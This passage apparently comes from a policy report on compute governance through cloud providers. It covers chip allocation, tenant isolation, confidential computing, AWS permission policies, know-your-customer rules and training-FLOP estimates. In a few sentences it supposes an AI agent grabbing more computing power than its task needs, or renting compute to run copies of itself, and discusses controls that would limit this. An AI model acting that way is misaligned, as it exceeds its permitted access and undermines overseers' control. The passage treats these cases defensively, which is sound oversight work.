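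Strategic ties also affect who gets capacity. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and keeps a fee when it sells access to the Claude models through its cloud. Jassy has credited the investment with helping Amazon's chip business, so supplying Anthropic also builds up a major customer for Trainium. For small companies, the useful tie is often to an investor. Some venture-capital firms now reserve clusters and rent them to the startups they back, or guarantee the startups' contracts. At one of them, Radical Ventures, David Katz negotiates with the heads of neoclouds by text message and tells suppliers about companies the firm has not yet decided to fund.

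Outside customers also compete with the providers' own AI teams. At Google, co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides the formal process and moves computing power to projects he thinks are important. The AI researcher Noam Shazeer, whom Google had paid $2.7 billion to bring back in 2024, left for OpenAI shortly after Google cut one team's allocation in favour of another project.

Neither the providers' published terms nor the reporting on these deals suggests that any provider ranks customers by the danger of the models they plan to train. The closest thing to such a judgement was Elon Musk's personal impression of Anthropic's senior staff. After SpaceX agreed to supply the company, he wrote that "no one set off my evil detector". Providers might ask about safety in private negotiations, but the answers don't seem to have decided who gets chips.

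As with quota reviews, the developers that train the most powerful models pass most easily. The shortage reduces the number of developers a regulator has to watch, but this side effect of the market would fade if supply caught up with demand.

### Why providers want commitments

Providers have good reasons to allocate chips this way. They must pay for land, buildings, power and chips long before they earn income from them, and a customer's signed promise helps them justify the spending or borrow the money. In his 2026 letter to investors, Jassy defended Amazon's spending plan by citing customer commitments for much of the coming capacity, according to CIO Dive. The companies that build for Anthropic can finance the data centres because Anthropic has promised to pay, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Nebius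 borrowed about $775 million in July 2026 against its GPUs and the income from its contracts. Without long commitments, providers would probably build less, and the shortage would last longer.

The commitments also protect providers from customers who misjudge their needs. Some startups had to resell leftover capacity after an expected surge in users never came. If they had rented by the hour, the provider would have absorbed the loss. A large deposit is a reasonable precaution when a supplier is buying expensive chips for a company that may go out of business within three years.

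Critics reply that this moves the risk onto customers less able to bear it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic must keep paying its suppliers while its customers can leave at any time. A young company faces the same mismatch with far less money. Zach Bratun-Glennon of Gradient Ventures, which invests in AI startups, warns that buying too much compute can bankrupt a startup, while buying too little stunts its growth. Evan Conrad, who runs the chip-rental company SF Compute, compares the new terms to a landlord suddenly demanding that a monthly tenant sign a five-year lease and pay a year's rent in advance.

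Some companies now contract for more capacity than they need because they fear they won't be able to get it later. This makes the shortage worse for everyone else. If a company resells its surplus, the provider's records also become a less reliable guide to who is training what, because someone else is using the machines.

The most worrying complaint for oversight is that desperate startups, once rejected, are increasingly making deals with unreliable providers, some of which lack proper security. SF Compute, which inspects data centres before renting out their chips, found one promising site in what looked like a converted chicken coop. A few hundred GPUs in such a place can't support a frontier run, but they are enough to fine-tune a smaller model, and the operator may lack both the staff and the software to check what its customers do.

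## Separating tenants and restricting permissions

A developer that trains a model on rented chips keeps its most valuable property, the model's weights, on someone else's computers. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without paying to train it. Theft matters for compute governance too, because a limit on training runs won't stop someone who has stolen a finished model. A cloud provider therefore has to keep its tenants out of each other's machines, and many customers want it to keep its own staff out too.

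### Shared servers and whole servers

A program called a hypervisor divides a physical server into virtual machines and stops each from reading the others' memory. AWS (2024) says its Nitro System uses a deliberately small hypervisor and handles storage and networking on separate cards, away from the processors that run customers' code. It also describes a security chip that protects the server's basic software from tampering.

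Programs that share parts of a processor can sometimes detect traces of each other's work. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* says the company never lets two customers' machines share a processor's inner caches, which are small, fast stores of data.

A customer can also rent a whole server with no hypervisor, known as bare metal. The GPU cloud company Lambda gives such customers direct control of the processors, memory, GPUs and disks, but keeps networking on a separate card that the server's operating system can't reach. Without this separation, a customer in full control of a server might be able to change its network settings and reach other tenants.

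Cloud providers can also rent out GPUs whole or in shares. Google Cloud offers anything from one-eighth of a GPU to many linked racks of 72 GPUs each, according to IT-Online's *Nvidia, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026). An eighth of a GPU is enough to try out a small model. For larger jobs, providers use "pass-through", which gives one virtual machine exclusive use of an entire GPU, as Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*. Tenants may still share a server, since Nvidia supports several protected virtual machines on one server, each with its own GPU.

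A developer on a dedicated cluster doesn't share its servers with other tenants, so none of them can reach its work by escaping from a virtual machine on the same server. The developer is still exposed to the provider's staff, anyone who breaks into the provider's management systems and people with physical access to the building.

The largest clusters tend to be of this kind. Google's A5X machines, which use Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, are bare metal, and IT-Online reports that Google can join up to 80,000 of these GPUs at a single site. By contrast, AWS offers Capacity Blocks, its short reservations of up to 64 machines, only with "default tenancy", so a customer can't pay extra to keep others off the physical server. This hardly matters for a machine with eight GPUs, which normally takes all the GPUs in its server, but a customer with a single H100 may well share the server with other customers.

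### Between tenants and between networks

When a tenant leaves, the next one gets the same chips, so all of the last tenant's work must be removed from them. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, in Nvidia's most protected mode, software cleans the GPU before the virtual machine shuts down, and the system destroys the encryption keys. Nvidia also works with cloud providers to stop malicious tenants from leaving a GPU damaged or unusable, because providers can't fully vet every customer before giving them direct access to hardware.

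Each tenant's machines also need a private network, which providers call a virtual private cloud. AWS runs this network on one of its separate cards. A tenant's machines can then exchange data freely with each other, but another tenant's machines have no route to them, even if they share a rack.

AWS goes further and blocks its own employees. According to AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators*, no one at AWS and no AWS system can log in to a Nitro server or read a customer's memory. AWSInsider (2024) quotes the company as saying this also covers any data customers send to a GPU or to AWS's own AI chips. Customers don't have to switch the protection on or change their code.

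These are AWS's descriptions of its own product, but they have some outside support. According to slides by AWS (2026), the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023 and affirmed AWS's claims. AWS has also written the limits on staff access into its service terms, so a customer could sue if AWS broke them.

Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a small component of the hypervisor that controls all access to customers' memory. AWS has a mathematical proof that this component keeps each machine's data private and unaltered in every sequence of events the proof covers, including starting, running and shutting down a machine. The proof assumes that the hardware and the compiler (the program that turns source code into processor instructions) work correctly. AWS has introduced the component on machines with Graviton5, its own general-purpose processor. The eight-GPU Nvidia machines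 that developers rent for training use other processors, so the strongest guarantee doesn't yet cover them.

### Confidential computing and attestation

Encryption protects data on disks and networks, but a chip normally has to decrypt data to work on it. Confidential computing protects the data then too, so that even the server's administrator can't read it. It relies on attestation, a signed report of what hardware and software is running, which the customer checks before sending anything secret.

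Nertney and Mandakolathur and Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describe the process for Nvidia's GPUs:

1. An Intel or AMD processor creates a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the hypervisor can't read.
2. The GPU confirms that Nvidia signed its firmware, the basic software built into the chip. It then agrees on an encryption key with the software in the virtual machine.
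3. The GPU signs a report on its identity and state, using a private key that Nvidia fused into the chip at the factory. The processor adds measurements of the virtual machine.
4. A verification service compares this evidence with a list of known good values.
5. If everything matches, the customer releases the keys that decrypt its model and data, and the work begins.

From then on, all data sent between the processor and the GPU is encrypted. The customer can check all of this without relying on the cloud provider, because Nvidia runs a verification service and Intel (2026) offers another that checks the virtual machine and its GPUs together. The customer still has to trust the chipmakers, who design the hardware, make the keys and run the services.

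Nvidia measured up to 98 per cent of normal speed with the protection on, in tests of inference. Encryption slows the movement of data between processor and GPU. Training on thousands of chips also requires sending gradients between servers at every step, so it could slow down more than inference.

The size of the protected area is another limit. On servers with eight Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100, all eight can belong to one confidential virtual machine, but the data they exchange is unencrypted. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts these links. According to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*, Rubin goes further and protects a full rack of 72 GPUs as a unit. In a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on 175 eight-H100 machines, each machine would need its own attestation, and the network between them would also need protection.

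*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) examines how Nvidia's system starts up and protects data, and identifies ways in which information might leak through channels outside the protected area. The researchers reported their findings to Nvidia's security team and proposed a mitigation for each mechanism they tested. Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the threats the system is meant to resist, which is an important exception for customers who use it because they distrust the company that owns the data center.

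Confidential computing on large GPU servers is also quite new. In March 2026 the cloud company Corvex (2026) announced that it was among the first to run it in production on Nvidia's eight-GPU B200 systems. In April, Google was still offering its confidential machines with a smaller Blackwell GPU only as a preview.

### Better isolation leaves the provider less to inspect

Technicians usually manage servers remotely through a small separate computer inside each one. It gives them access to the whole machine, including the GPU's performance counters, which record how the chip is being used. Someone with these readings could infer a good deal about the customer's program, so in confidential mode Nvidia switches the counters off and limits outside monitoring of the GPU to basic information about the card's health.

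Measures that stop an attacker from learning what a tenant is doing also stop a provider from verifying it for a regulator, because both would use much the same data. Heim and colleagues pointed out that checking training data or safety tests requires access to the customer's code and data, and AWS says it has built a cloud in which such access is impossible. To inspect a customer's workload for a regulator, AWS would have to redesign its servers and rewrite its terms, or ask the customer to hand over the information.

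Providers will probably lose the most information about the developers that regulators most want to watch. Nvidia designed one form of confidential computing for AI labs with dedicated servers. In this setup, the lab runs all the software, and the infrastructure owner has no access to what happens inside the servers. With a managed training service, the provider can at least tell that the job is training, but a lab with 50,000 GPUs is less likely to use one than a small customer is.

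The provider still knows who rents the chips, how many and for how long, and it can use billing and power data to estimate a run's size. It can also stop the work, since, as Nertney and Mandakolathur acknowledge, nothing in Nvidia's design prevents the server's operator from cutting the power or the network. Strong isolation affects the four roles that Heim and colleagues proposed for providers differently: it improves security, leaves record keeping and enforcement mostly intact, and makes detailed verification much harder.

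Heim and colleagues also suggested that confidential computing might solve this problem by letting customers prove facts about their work without revealing it. A developer could run training software that records which data it uses and which safety tests it performs, and attestation would show that the approved software was running. Current attestation reports are much more limited. Nvidia's attestation service confirms that a GPU is genuine and runs authentic firmware, but it gives a regulator no information about the model.

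A deeper difficulty is that the present systems are designed to protect the customer from the provider, while a regulator would need protection from the customer. In Nvidia's version for AI labs, the lab's own administrators remain trusted, so they could change the software that produces the records. AWS comes closer to what a regulator would need, because it lets customers build machines that lock out even their own staff and can prove this through attestation. Someone outside the developer's company would still have to review the training software at the start and after every change.

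Weakening isolation so that providers could inspect tenants' workloads would be a mistake. Thieves and spies could exploit the same access, and providers can estimate the size of a training run without it. Regulators who want to know about training data and safety tests would do better to require evidence from the developer.

### How a cloud decides whether to allow an action

Isolation protects a tenant from outsiders, while permissions control what people and programs can do inside the tenant's own accounts. On AWS, every request to start a machine or buy a reservation comes from an identified user or role. A role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on temporarily.

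AWS refuses any request that no policy allows. To get permission, a user needs a grant, and the action must also fall within every ceiling that applies. One ceiling is the permission boundary, which limits a single user or role. Another is the service control policy, which covers whole accounts in a company's AWS organisation. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* gives a rule that, for a typical request, comes down to:

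allowed actions = granted ∩ within the permission boundary ∩ within the service control policy

The symbol ∩ means that an action must appear in all the sets. An explicit denial in any of these policies overrides every grant.

Ceilings don't grant permissions themselves, so a user can have both a ceiling and a grant and still be unable to do anything. In an example from AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*, Shirley's boundary covers storage, monitoring and virtual machines, but her only grant allows her to create new users. She can't create users because that is outside her boundary, and she can't start a virtual machine because nobody has granted her that permission.

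### One company's rules for GPUs

Suppose an AI company has three AWS accounts. The management account controls the organisation, and the Clusters account buys reservations and runs large training jobs. The Research account is for everyone else, including AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. The company has given these agents cloud credentials so they can run experiments.

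To limit researchers and agents to small GPU machines, the company attaches a service control policy to the Research account. The policy denies purchases of Capacity Blocks and other reservations. It also denies launches of any machine type except the p5.4xlarge, which has one H100, and a few ordinary types without GPUs. The company can adapt much of this from AWS's *Example SCPs for Amazon Elastic Compute Cloud (Amazon EC2)*, which includes a policy that blocks every machine type except one.

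The agents get their own role, with a permission boundary that lets them start and stop small machines and read training data but not change anyone's permissions.

| Who makes the request | Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Start a p5.4xlarge with one H100 | Allowed | The researcher has a grant and every ceiling permits it |
| Researcher | Start a p6-b200.48xlarge with eight B200s | Refused | The service control policy denies it, whatever the researcher's grants |
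| AI agent | Start a p6-b200.48xlarge | Refused | The service control policy and the agent's boundary both exclude it |
| AI agent | Create a role with wider permissions | Refused | The agent's boundary excludes changes to permissions |
| Root user of the Research account | Buy a Capacity Block | Refused | The service control policy binds even the account's most powerful login |
| Buyer in the Clusters account | Buy a Capacity Block of 64 machines | Allowed | The buyer has a grant and the policy doesn't cover this account |
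| Administrator in the management account | Start a p6-b200.48xlarge | Allowed | Service control policies never apply to this account |

AWS applies the same rules to an agent as to a person, because it evaluates the credentials sent with each request. If the company let agents use researchers' credentials, the agents would have all the researchers' permissions. Service control policies would not restrict an agent with credentials for the management account.

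The ban on creating roles matters because delegation is risky. In an AWS example, an administrator, María, lets her colleague Zhang create users as long as he attaches a permissions boundary that she wrote. AWS rejects the request if he forgets the boundary, but he can still create a user with access to stored data that he can't read himself. María accepts this risk with a colleague, but a company has less reason to accept it with an agent that can create users quickly and at any hour.

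The company would need to close gaps in these rules. The rules restrict the type of machine a researcher may start but not the number, which the quota limits. They also cover only the actions they name. Someone barred from starting large virtual machines might still be able to run a training job through SageMaker, AWS's managed machine-learning service, because that is a separate action. To stop a customer from starting new work, AWS itself uses a policy that lists dozens of actions across its services.

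### Who can change the limits

| Limit | Who can change it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Permission boundary | Administrators of the customer's account | One user or role |
| Service control policy | The customer's management account | Users and roles in the accounts it covers, but nobody in the management account |
| AWS's managed policies | AWS, although customers can lift some by activating more features | Projects in a new version of AWS that only some customers have |
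| Quota | AWS, usually at the customer's request | Everyone in the account |

Customers control most of these ceilings, but in one case AWS uses the same policy language to restrict its customers. AWS's *Managed policies for your organization* describes a new version of the service, open to a limited number of customers so far, in which AWS writes some policies that the customer can't edit. On both the free and the standard paid plan, customers may start ordinary virtual machines, but AWS blocks them from buying Capacity Blocks, making other reservations or using spot capacity.

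A customer can remove this block by activating AWS's advanced features. Another policy still stops people working on a project from closing its account or taking it out of the organisation. AWS therefore already has most of what it would need to enforce a legal limit on who may rent a cluster: a block that the customer can't edit, a condition for removing it, and a rule against taking an account out of the organisation. A government could require an identity check or a licence as the condition.

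The same system includes an optional spending limit. As a project nears its limit, AWS stops it from starting new virtual machines and SageMaker training jobs. A running total of spending resembles a training threshold more than a quota does, because it grows over time. A provider could keep a similar total of GPU-hours, then block new launches and shut down running machines once a customer reached a legal maximum. But customers need the same permission to start a virtual machine whether they plan to train a model or serve one.

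Limits that customers set for themselves can still make AI development safer. Suppose a developer promises not to train any model above 10²⁵ FLOP until its safety team approves the run, and uses a service control policy to keep everyone outside the Clusters account from starting large machines. The policy would stop an impatient research team, a thief with a researcher's password, or an AI agent that tried to get more computing power than its task required. The last case becomes more important as AI systems do more of the research at leading labs.

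But the policy wouldn't stop the company's leaders, who control the management account and can change the policy at any time. They can even turn off service control policies altogether, which detaches all of them at once, according to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*. AWS would then process the launch like any other, since it enforces the customer's current rules and has no duty to enforce the old ones. The promise would bind the company only if someone outside it controlled the policy.

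## Verifying who the customer is

A cloud provider can't enforce a legal limit on renting chips from account names alone, because they don't show who the customer is. Suppose a law capped each customer at 1,000 H100s. A company with two subsidiaries could rent 3,000 if its provider treated the three companies as separate customers, so the provider needs to find out who owns each company.

A know-your-customer (KYC) check verifies who a customer is, who owns it and what it intends to do. Banks must carry out these checks by law, but cloud providers have mostly decided for themselves what to ask. When the US Commerce Department consulted on the subject in 2021, respondents described no uniform practice beyond collecting an email address and a payment method, according to *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which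 runs export controls. These details reveal very little about a customer's owners.

### From the first question to renewal

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) contains a detailed list of questions for the cloud customers who use the most AI chips. A rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 also includes a detailed list for cloud customers, and its text is reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. The lists overlap a good deal, and a provider could combine them into a single procedure.

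The provider first establishes that the customer exists. It collects the company's legal name, any other names it uses, its registered address and proof of incorporation. It then compares these with company registers and government lists, such as the US Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled goods. These checks catch invented and blacklisted companies. They take little extra work for a real company, which has already given its bank most of the same documents. They don't catch shell companies, which are properly registered but have no business of their own and may exist only to hide their owners.

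To find out who is behind a shell company, the provider asks for its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. The Commerce proposal counts anyone who holds at least 25 per cent of a company or has "substantial control" over it. Egan and Heim propose recording each owner's date of birth, nationality, home address and official identity number. Commerce left out national identity numbers because respondents considered them too burdensome to verify. Asking for beneficial owners works well when one person owns the shell company, but if five people own 20 per cent each, none of them reaches the threshold, and the provider has to judge who has substantial control. Commerce was still asking for comments on how to define that phrase.

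Both lists define a beneficial owner as a human being. To apply a cap to a whole corporate group, the provider also needs the name of the ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership, which neither list includes. Asking for the name would add one line to a form, but checking it would take longer because the provider may have to follow the chain through several countries' company registers, some of which don't show shareholders.

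Next, the provider asks where the customer has its main office and where it will use the machines. It can compare the answers with the IP addresses its systems automatically record when people log in. If a company gives an address in one country but all its engineers log in from another, the provider should ask further questions. A customer can disguise its location by routing its connection through another country, so a match is only weak evidence of its real location.

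Providers need payment details anyway, so collecting them adds almost no work. These details can reveal hidden links between customers, such as two supposedly unrelated companies paying from the same bank account. Egan and Heim treat an unclear source of funds as a warning sign and suggest that a customer who won't explain it could lose access.

Cloud providers can easily ask customers about their intended use, but the answer is hard to check. Egan and Heim propose that providers ask for a general description and compare it with the order, including the number of chips and how the customer wants them networked. A customer that says it will run a small chatbot but orders 5,000 GPUs on one fast network has probably not disclosed everything it plans to do.

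If the customer is a reseller, which rents machines to rent them out again, someone has to ask the final user all these questions. The Commerce proposal would have required US providers to ensure that their foreign resellers did so. A provider would have had 30 days to drop a reseller that it knew had not fixed its failings. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that teaching resellers the rules would take each provider three weeks of a manager's time and ten hours of a lawyer's, at a cost of $15,730. It could not estimate how many foreign resellers there were, because providers keep that information private.

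Customer information can also go out of date, for example when a company changes owners after passing the check. The Commerce proposal would have required customers to report new beneficial owners and providers to verify the details again periodically. Egan and Heim also propose reviewing customers whose orders grow well beyond their stated project.

The bureau put the average cost of collecting and verifying a new customer's details at 20 minutes of a manager's time, or $39. A company with owners in several countries would surely cost more to verify. But Nebius charges $4.50 an hour for an H100, so $39 pays for less than nine hours on one GPU. Renting 1,400 H100s for nine months, enough for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, would cost about $41 million. Even a $40,000 investigation would add only 0.1 per cent to that bill.

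### Checking only the largest users

Egan and Heim's scheme would exempt most cloud customers because it would apply only above a threshold of total computation. They suggested setting the threshold at the level used to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4. Providers can calculate a customer's total from the chip-hours they bill. Providers would have to complete the checks before a customer reached the threshold, or else end its access.

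Egan and Heim expect few surprises or borderline cases. The largest users already negotiate their orders with sales staff, and most other customers use far too little computing power to come near the threshold.

Providers would report to the government any customer who matched a "high-risk" profile. Most of the warning signs concern the customer's identity, such as being on a sanctions list or having strong ties to a country of concern. But one is a request for far more computing power than developers typically use for leading models, which could alert the government to an unusually large run by a company with no suspicious connections.

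Requiring a verified legal entity behind every large account might also make it harder for an AI system to rent its own computing power, for instance to run copies of itself. The requirement would not stop an agent that already had a verified company's cloud credentials.

Evasion is the main difficulty. US banks must report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and some customers responded by splitting their payments into smaller ones. Congress made this practice, called structuring, a crime. An AI developer could similarly divide its work among subsidiaries or providers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates KYC as feasible in the near term for a single provider but identifies coordination between providers as the hard part.

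Egan and Heim suggest that providers compare their records using private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the others. But the technique will find no match if one provider has recorded a subsidiary and the other its sister company, so both need to have recorded the parent company.

The threshold would also need frequent revision. In 2023 it would have covered only a handful of models. A run the size of GPT-4's now needs only a small share of a large data centre, so the same threshold would cover many more customers. Egan and Heim wanted the government to review the threshold regularly. Raising it would limit the number of customers covered, but would also exempt developers who could train models as powerful as the best of 2023.

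### The US attempt to make checks compulsory

Before it turned to AI, the US government wanted identity checks on cloud customers because foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them and moving on before investigators could trace them. On 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose such checks for foreign customers of US cloud providers.

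President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 extended the plan to AI, calling for similar checks by foreign resellers and for reports on foreign customers who trained large models. The order only directed the department to propose identity checks, though *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes it as having imposed them on providers.

On 29 January 2024 the department published a proposal that would have required every US provider of infrastructure as a service to have a written "customer identification program". Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, this part had no computing threshold, so it covered free trials and single servers as well as large clusters. Providers would have had to work out whether each customer and its beneficial owners were American, and verify the identity of any who were not. If all of them were American, the provider would have had no further duties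 under the rule.

The proposal demanded more detail than existing US sanctions and export controls, according to law firm Gibson Dunn's briefing *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024). Providers would have had to certify their programmes every year and report how often they had failed to verify a customer. A provider with an approved programme to deter abuse could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks, according to a summary by another law firm, Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The exemption would not have covered the reports on AI training.

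A provider would have had 15 days to report a transaction with a foreign customer that could result in training a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The report would have included the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip and the security measures protecting the model's weights. A US company would also have had to report buying a stake in a foreign developer if it paid partly with cloud credits and had reason to believe that the developer would use them to train such a model.

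These reports would have given the government information that quota forms don't collect, but the provider could have sold the computing power without waiting for approval. The proposal did not specify how large a model had to be to require a report, because the department planned to set the technical conditions later.

Gibson Dunn expected a final rule within months. In March 2025, more than a year after the proposal was published, AGORA still listed the rule as not finalised. By then President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, which was the basis for the training reports and the reseller checks. The checks on direct customers came from his own 2021 order, so the department could in principle still finalise that part. In June 2026, *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) still described cloud KYC as a past proposal. Some due diligence has since become compulsory under a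 different rule, the remote-access rule of November 2026.

### Privacy, cost and lost business

The internet infrastructure industry opposed the proposal. The trade group i2Coalition (2024) expressed "grave concerns" about the harm to a wide range of companies and to internet users who value their privacy. Providers would have had to store names, addresses, payment details and login records for every foreign customer, even students with trial servers. These records would be an attractive target for thieves.

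The Commerce Department responded by limiting access to employees who needed the records and calling for safeguards such as encryption. Egan and Heim's scheme addresses the objection better because it would collect personal details only from the owners and managers of very large users and would not require providers to read anyone's code or data.

Privacy law is a harder problem. Respondents in 2021 wanted any rule to be consistent with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts what companies may do with personal data. The bureau answered that the information was either unprotected or covered by exemptions, but gave no detailed legal analysis. Goemans and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, for the view that cloud KYC is incompatible with privacy rules. They add that nobody has yet studied in depth whether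 governing AI through the cloud is legally feasible.

Competition law could also be an obstacle, because rivals that share customer information may breach it. Egan and Heim note that US authorities have said a well-designed scheme for sharing cyber-threat information would be unlikely to cause antitrust problems. For KYC, Egan and Heim recommend official guidance and, if necessary, legal protection.

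The bureau estimated that the rule would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year in total, a range too wide to be of much use. The low figure is based on 25 affected providers, while the high one adds all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the US, most of which probably don't resell cloud services. The bureau also assumed that each provider would open between 100 and 1,000 accounts a year that needed checks, which is surely far too few for a company like AWS. Checking a million accounts at $39 each would cost $39 million. Banks' experience also suggests that costs could be high, since US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion complying with financial-crime rules in 2022.

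Small companies would feel the burden most. The department refused to exempt them, arguing that attackers could get in through any unregulated provider, but it would have let resellers adopt their supplier's programme instead of writing their own. Its argument makes sense for hacking, where one server may be enough, but is much weaker for large training runs, which a small reseller without thousands of GPUs can't host. A computing threshold would remove most of the cost while still covering the customers who matter for AI.

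Some respondents warned that the department's proposed powers to restrict foreign accounts would drive customers to providers abroad. The department would have had to consider the competitive harm to US providers before using those powers. Egan and Heim also worry about checks that only one country requires, and want the US to agree common standards with other countries that host many data centres. The current shortage makes it harder for a large customer to leave, but Anthropic's deals with newer cloud companies show that a well-funded one can find alternatives.

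A final group of respondents doubted that checks would work at all, because skilled hackers can evade identity verification. A large AI developer would find that harder because its orders are worth tens of millions of dollars, but it could still hide its parent company, particularly if it rented through someone else.

### Finding the parent behind a reseller

Suppose Tarvik, an imaginary publicly traded company, has already rented as many chips as a legal cap allows. Its largest shareholder owns 9 per cent. Tarvik owns all of Pellworth, a small company in Singapore. Pellworth rents 1,400 H100s from Osmer, a Malaysian reseller, which rents them from a large US cloud. Everyone answers the questions truthfully.

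| Who asks | Question | Answer | Does it identify Tarvik? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cloud asks Osmer | Who are you, and who owns you? | Osmer and its founder | No |
| US cloud asks Osmer | Who will use the machines? | Pellworth | No, but it names the real user |
| Osmer asks Pellworth | What are your legal name and address? | Pellworth, Singapore | No |
| Osmer asks Pellworth | Which people own at least 25 per cent or have substantial control? | Pellworth's managing director | No |
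| Osmer asks Pellworth | Where will you use the machines? | Singapore, and the city where Tarvik has its head office | Only a hint |
| Osmer asks Pellworth | How will you pay? | From Pellworth's own bank account | No |
| Osmer asks Pellworth | What will you use the machines for? | Training a language model | No |
| Osmer asks Pellworth | Which company ultimately controls you? | Tarvik | Yes |

A careful reviewer might find Tarvik earlier by tracing Pellworth's shares or deciding that Tarvik's chief executive has substantial control. But Pellworth can answer the question about beneficial owners in good faith without mentioning its parent, because no individual owns 25 per cent of the group. The last question is the only direct one about the parent, and neither list includes it.

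Osmer would then have to pass the answer on. Under the 2024 proposal, the US cloud would have received Osmer's written procedures and its reports on large training runs, but not the names of its other customers. Unless Pellworth's work was large enough to report, the cloud would have seen only that Osmer was renting 1,400 GPUs. If Tarvik also rented from the cloud directly, the cloud would not have known to add the two amounts. To enforce a cap on a corporate group, the cloud would need Osmer to report each large user's ultimate parent and number of chips.

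If Tarvik had set up Pellworth in Delaware and appointed an American managing director, the provider might have concluded that the customer and its only beneficial owner were both American, in which case the identity checks would not have applied.

Pellworth could also falsely claim to have no parent company. Osmer would then have to rely on Singapore's company register and on the logins from Tarvik's home city. Neither check is expensive for an order this size, but Osmer would lose a large customer if it discovered the parent, so a regulator would have reason to inspect Osmer's checks.

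## Measuring a customer's use against a training threshold

Once a cloud provider knows which accounts belong to the same corporate group, it can add up the group's use. But it can't tell from its quotas whether the group has passed a training threshold, because a threshold applies to all the computation that goes into a model. A customer can stay within a quota of 2,048 GPUs and still pass a threshold if it trains a model on them for long enough.

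*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) distinguishes "computational power", the capacity a customer has at a given moment, from "compute", the amount of computation the customer has done over a period. A provider can calculate compute from computational power only if it also knows how long the chips ran and what share of their capacity the customer used.

### From chips to total FLOP

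The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the EU's AI Act give developers two methods of estimating their training compute. One multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, their utilisation and the number of seconds they run.

The provider knows from its billing records how many chips a developer used and for how long. If the developer used different numbers of chips at different times, the Commission advises calculating each period separately and adding the results.

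Peak speed depends on the chip and on the number format, which is how many bits the chip uses for each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, describes 16-bit numbers as the usual format for training. Chips are typically about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the format, so a developer that switches to 8-bit numbers can reach a threshold in fewer days on the same chips.

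Utilisation is the hardest term for a provider to determine. It is typically 20 to 60 per cent for language models, according to Erben and colleagues, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for earlier calculations to finish. A provider can assume a figure or estimate one from measurements such as power draw and traffic between chips.

The Commission's other method starts from the model instead of the hardware. For many language models it comes down to:

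total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to correct the weights. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7.5 × 10²² operations (FLOP). For Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues found that this shortcut came within about 6 per cent of a more detailed calculation.

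A cloud provider usually can't use this formula, because it doesn't know the size of the model or the amount of training text. But a regulator could compare the developer's figure, based on the model, with the provider's figure, based on the hardware. Erben and colleagues would treat an implausible gap, one of more than tenfold, as evidence that the developer had broken the rules. The two methods rarely differ by more than a factor of two, so a regulator could reasonably start asking questions about a much smaller gap.

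Even an honest estimate is approximate. The Commission allows a 30 per cent margin of error, so a developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used slightly more than 10²⁵.

### What the largest AWS reservation can do

AWS's Capacity Blocks give a company at most 2,048 GPUs at a time. If these are H100s, with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and 40 per cent utilisation, their combined speed is:

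2,048 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 8.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

At that speed, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 12.3 million seconds, or 143 days. A B200 has a 16-bit peak of roughly 2,250 trillion FLOP per second, so 2,048 of them would need 63 days. The table shows how this time changes with utilisation and number format.

| 2,048 GPUs | 20% utilisation | 40% utilisation | 60% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 286 days | 143 days | 95 days |
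| H100, 8-bit | 143 days | 71 days | 48 days |
| B200, 16-bit | 126 days | 63 days | 42 days |
| B200, 8-bit | 63 days | 31 days | 21 days |

Only one of these twelve runs takes longer than six months, the maximum length of a block. The 8-bit figures are best cases, since developers usually keep part of the work in higher-precision formats. The estimates for the same 2,048 H100s range from 48 to 286 days, so a provider that predicts when a customer will reach a threshold has to state its assumptions.

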